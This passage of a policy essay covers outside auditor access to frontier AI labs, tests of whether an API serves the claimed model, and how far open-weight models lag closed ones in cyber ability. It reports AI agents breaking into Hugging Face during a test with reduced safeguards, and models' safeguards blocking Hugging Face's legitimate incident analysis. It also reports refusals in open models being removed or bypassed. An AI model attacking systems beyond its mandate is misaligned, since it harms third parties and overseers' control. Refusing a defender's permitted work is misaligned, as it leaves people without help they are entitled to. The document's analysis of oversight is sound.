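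RUSI's report rates how much each kind of access could contribute to each kind of harm. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including staff from frontier AI companies. A selection of the ratings follows.

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
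| Questions and answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |

"High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, not that it is likely to happen. The authors call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and AI companies have an interest in how dangerous outside access appears. But the ratings don't simply favour secrecy, since they include some risk even for ordinary questions and answers.

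Hurel and colleagues match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. To guard against theft, the developer would let evaluators use the weights only inside protected hardware from which they can't export data. Both sides would log and review sessions, and the contract would require evaluators to destroy their data afterwards. To guard against stolen logins, evaluators would use hardware security keys and pass a security assessment before getting access. Their accounts would expire automatically, because an attacker could use a forgotten account.

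Most of these are ordinary security measures that AI companies could adopt now. They deal with leaks, but if a developer doesn't want an auditor to look, someone else has to decide what the auditor may see.

### Six days at OpenAI

Even with access to internal records, auditors may not have enough time to read them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from another non-profit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site, and that two further invitations brought the total to six.

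The three investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators had only six days on site, so they had little chance to check all of it themselves.

### How far the September pledges have gone

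In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company for months can follow a model through training and ask its developers why they made particular decisions.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a six-person team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the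 redacted content.

This is close to what Anthropic promised, but so far it applies to only one evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the narrower task of reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But the first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, which it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine.

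On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Each assessor gets only what OpenAI agrees is necessary for that assessor's task.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Main limit |
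|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Meets only employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then tests its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to raw reasoning | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
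| Goodfire | Studies models' internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for work that Transluce, a non-profit, will start in early December. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve its staff, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers can't keep an unwelcome finding from the people who oversee them.

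Apollo has agreed to similar conditions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it would be unflattering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further rule that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against gossip, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether some kinds of evidence reach the public.

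Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She notes that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, where staff might mention a problem that no outsider would think to ask about. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time. Its first outline, in September, had already made access subject to legal, security and intellectual property constraints, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

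By the end of November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had begun a narrower programme than the one Altman described. Both companies still choose who examines them and can end the arrangement, since no law requires it.

### Which model answered?

An auditor may examine one model thoroughly while customers get answers from another. The provider could have replaced the audited model with a smaller one or compressed its weights to save money. Customers can't verify the model name given in the API's reply. Some of the researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 already wanted to know exactly which model an API was giving them.

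For an open-weight model, a customer can run the published weights and compare their answers with those from the API. Language models answer the same prompt differently each time, so the customer has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. In its simplest form, it is

D = S_RR + S_AA − 2S_RA,

where S_RR is the average similarity between two answers from the reference model, S_AA is the average between two answers from the API, and S_RA is the average between one of each. If the models are the same, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero.

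Suppose a prompt asks for "heads" or "tails", and the reference model outputs "heads" 50% of the time while the API outputs it 60% of the time. If a pair of answers scores 1 when they match and 0 when they don't, the average score is 0.5 for two reference answers (S_RR), 0.52 for two API answers (S_AA) and 0.5 for one of each (S_RA). D is therefore 0.5 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.02. To test whether chance could explain this, the customer pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, repeating this thousands of times. If random splits rarely produce a D as large as the original, the models probably differ.

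Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the published weights. A provider might have openly compressed the weights or had a software fault, so the mismatches don't prove that anyone cheated.

The test requires many more answers when the difference is small. To distinguish 50% from 60% with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the customer needs about 380 answers from each model. To distinguish 50% from 51%, they need about 39,000. A lightly compressed model might differ this little from the original, and a provider could produce the same difference by sending only one request in ten to the substitute.

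Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text were poor at detecting when a provider served a compressed version of a model or only occasionally substituted another one. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send those to the genuine model. Comparing token probabilities worked better, because they contain much more information than the sampled word alone, but many providers don't return them.

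Customers of a closed model have no reference copy to compare its answers against. They can detect that the answers have changed since last month, but not whether last month's model was the one the provider claimed to be serving. An embedded evaluator could help by collecting answers from the weights they examined and comparing them with answers bought anonymously from the public service. The provider couldn't easily give the evaluator special treatment, because the anonymous requests would look like any other customer's.

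Attestation could provide more direct proof. If the hardware's signed statement included a hash of the weights, and the protected program signed each answer, a customer could check that the answer came from the same file the auditor had tested, without seeing the weights. But researchers with physical access to a machine have forged attestations, and here the provider owns the machine and has an incentive to cheat. Attestation would therefore be better at catching a provider's mistakes than at stopping deliberate deception.

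## What does withholding weights achieve when open-weight models are close behind?

Egress limits, encrypted reasoning and embedded evaluators protect or examine one company's model, but they can't stop another company from publishing the weights of a model that is almost as good. If that happens five months later, the first company has delayed public access to weights at that level of ability by five months. After that, anyone who wants to use them for an attack can download the substitute and run it without an account or outside monitoring.

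The delay restarts with each new model, so attackers who depend on open weights stay some months behind the best hosted models. The value of this delay depends on how long it lasts and how defenders use it.

### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model's score on a test and find the first closed model that matched it. The lag is the time between the two releases, and it keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026. It scored 337 on an index of general ability, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Researchers can therefore get different answers by measuring on different dates.

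The method can measure the lag only for levels of ability that open-weight models have already reached. Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index in December with 368 points, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach that score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) also distinguishes the lag at a given level of ability from the distance to the best closed model.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January. It measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines test results into one score. The average gap was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

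In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate of the gap in cybersecurity alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

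AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks by themselves. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released in most of 2025. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it didn't tune its setup to them.

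AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. The results also don't show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the test. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, named the closed models that GLM-5.2 most resembled, and their release dates give the first two lags below. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, based on how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the two most recent estimates.

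| Test | Published in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2's overall ability | July | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2's cyber skills | July | About 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | September | 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September | About 7 months |
| Cyber skills, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model | October | 6–7 months |

A model can be close behind in one field and far behind in another. GLM-5.2 was closer in cybersecurity than overall, but the reverse seems true of Moonshot's Kimi K3. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. But CAISI gave it a score of 32% in a joint British and American test of how far models could get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

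The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found open-weight models about 5.7 months behind closed ones in cyber skills, and that the length of cyber task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the best open-weight model can automate tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. When the closed models could manage about three hours of expert work, the open ones could manage about an hour and a half.

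### The case for withholding weights

AISI calls the lag "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Even a short delay is useful if it comes before attackers can first use a new ability, because later open-weight models can't exploit flaws that defenders have already repaired.

Supporters of withholding also point out that published weights can't be recalled, so a developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is can keep the weights now and publish them later. Safeguards inside the model offer little protection once the weights are public. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and still did most of its normal work. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes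 refused the tasks it was given, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

*DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, argues that while a state may be able to build its own model, published weights also give dangerous abilities to criminals and other groups that couldn't.

Withholding one model's weights does little to stop a rival from publishing its own, but the rival may accept some of the same reasoning. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the delay at two weeks. That is a small fraction of the lag AISI measured, but it shows that a developer can give defenders a head start and still publish the weights.

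### The case for open weights

People who favour open weights want control over the systems they depend on. A bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its records to a provider. It can adapt the model to its work, and nobody else can retire or change it. Researchers can inspect the weights, which some safety research requires. AISI acknowledges all these benefits in the same article that warns about misuse.

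Another argument is that if every defender used one hosted model, an outage, an overcautious classifier or a government order like the one against Claude Fable 5 could stop them all at once. Transformer reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warned of "one single point of attack, one single source of failure".

In the security company Hacktron's *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain that hidden safeguards can make a model worse at security work without the customer knowing why, whereas an open refusal is at least clear. A company that runs its own copy can rule out a change by the provider as one possible cause.

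Price also matters. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase all use Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60 to 90% less to run than American alternatives. Attackers benefit from low prices too. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

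But many people who can download the largest models can't run them. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 TB, and Mozilla's listed setup for serving it has at least 64 AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores about 10 points lower than the leading model on the index Mozilla used, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores about 23 points lower. A small hospital or a lone criminal would have to rent machines or use a weaker model, so for them the lag is longer than the published estimates.

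### Hugging Face turns to GLM-5.2

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. Several days later, OpenAI said that two of its own models had carried it out while running with reduced safeguards in a test. Hugging Face had tried to use leading US models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the work.

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier, to analyse and contain the attack. The model's licence allows commercial use without registration, so the company didn't have to ask for permission.

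This is good evidence that a provider's safeguards can hinder a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the weights of the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber skills but still good enough for the job. A hosted model with fewer restrictions might also have worked if its provider had approved Hugging Face in time.

Nvidia cited the attack when it formed a security alliance with 36 other companies, including Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not among them. Members can share open models, data and defensive tools. The alliance's stated aim is to give defenders AI they can inspect, modify and run on their own machines. Nvidia also released an open-source project meant to make AI behaviour easier to test and trace, and it wants policymakers to treat open models as essential to security.

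Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models, since companies that run their own models need chips. Huang has said that free AI should be great for chips and data centres. Anthropic warns about GLM-5.3 and sells access to closed models that compete with it. Independent tests therefore deserve more weight than either company's statements, though these interests don't make either company wrong.

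### How long the lag will last

If open-weight models are about to catch up, withholding weights will soon achieve nothing. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, and open-weight models gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5). At those rates, they would catch up in about 11 months.

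Other measurements give no reason to expect this. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with no steady trend. For cyber skills, AISI's range fell, but Epoch's October figure is near the top of that range. These numbers come from different tests, so they can't show whether the cyber lag has started to grow again.

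A shortage of chips could keep open-weight models from catching up. In comments to investors that leaked in July, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Better defences against distillation might lengthen the lag.

The lag also depends on which developers choose to publish their weights. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Straight Arrow News reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing stopped Chinese developers from publishing the weights of those models, the lag could roughly double even if Chinese laboratories could still build the same models.

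All these estimates use public release dates. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have much better models internally, and that Chinese laboratories catch up with the publicly released models while American companies spend months testing new ones. Those months help defenders only if the companies give them access to the model before its release.

### Whether defenders use the time

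Mozilla is the best-documented example of a defender using early access. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. That is about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains why the company expects defenders to win. Until now, an attacker could spend months of expert work on finding one flaw, while the defender had to find them all. If a model can cheaply find every flaw a human expert could, the defender can find them before an attacker does. Mozilla says it has found no type of flaw that people can detect but Mythos Preview can't.

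But finding and fixing a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the update. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can reveal the flaw before the update is out. Epoch's researchers tested this by giving GLM-5.3 a released version of Firefox and the public code changes made since. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in 12 to 48 hours each. Epoch put the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack.

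Each attack also used a previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Months of early access had therefore not made Firefox safe. The same approach with GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, even though the researchers spent around $100,000.

Closed models can do similar work. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working attacks, and concluded that defenders face a much larger threat while they wait for updates. A developer writing on jyn.dev thinks the hard part that remains is installing the fixes. A browser maker can update its users quickly, but a hospital may have to take equipment out of service to update it. Extra months help the hospital only if it uses them to install fixes.

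Open-weight models may be catching up faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in June, two months after Mythos Preview appeared, GLM-5.2 was already roughly comparable to Mythos at finding certain kinds of flaw. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building attacks. This would favour defenders, who can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

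The advantage may not last. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the model produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so on this test Glasswing's partners had a lead of only about four months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that soon after GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards.

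### Whether vetted access arrives in time

Mozilla and Hugging Face had opposite experiences with American models. Anthropic was already working with Mozilla and had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox over two weeks, so Mozilla was an obvious candidate for early access to Mythos Preview. Hugging Face needed help during an attack and couldn't get it from the models it tried.

Two cases are too few to tell how often honest defenders go without help. Providers could give better evidence by publishing how long they take to approve requests from organisations under attack and how many they turn down.

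An organisation using an open-weight model doesn't have to wait for approval, but it does have to prepare. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* notes that an organisation running its own model is also responsible for infrastructure, security and updates. Hugging Face had an advantage because open models are its business. A hospital without suitable machines or staff who know how to run a large model couldn't have done the same in the middle of an attack.
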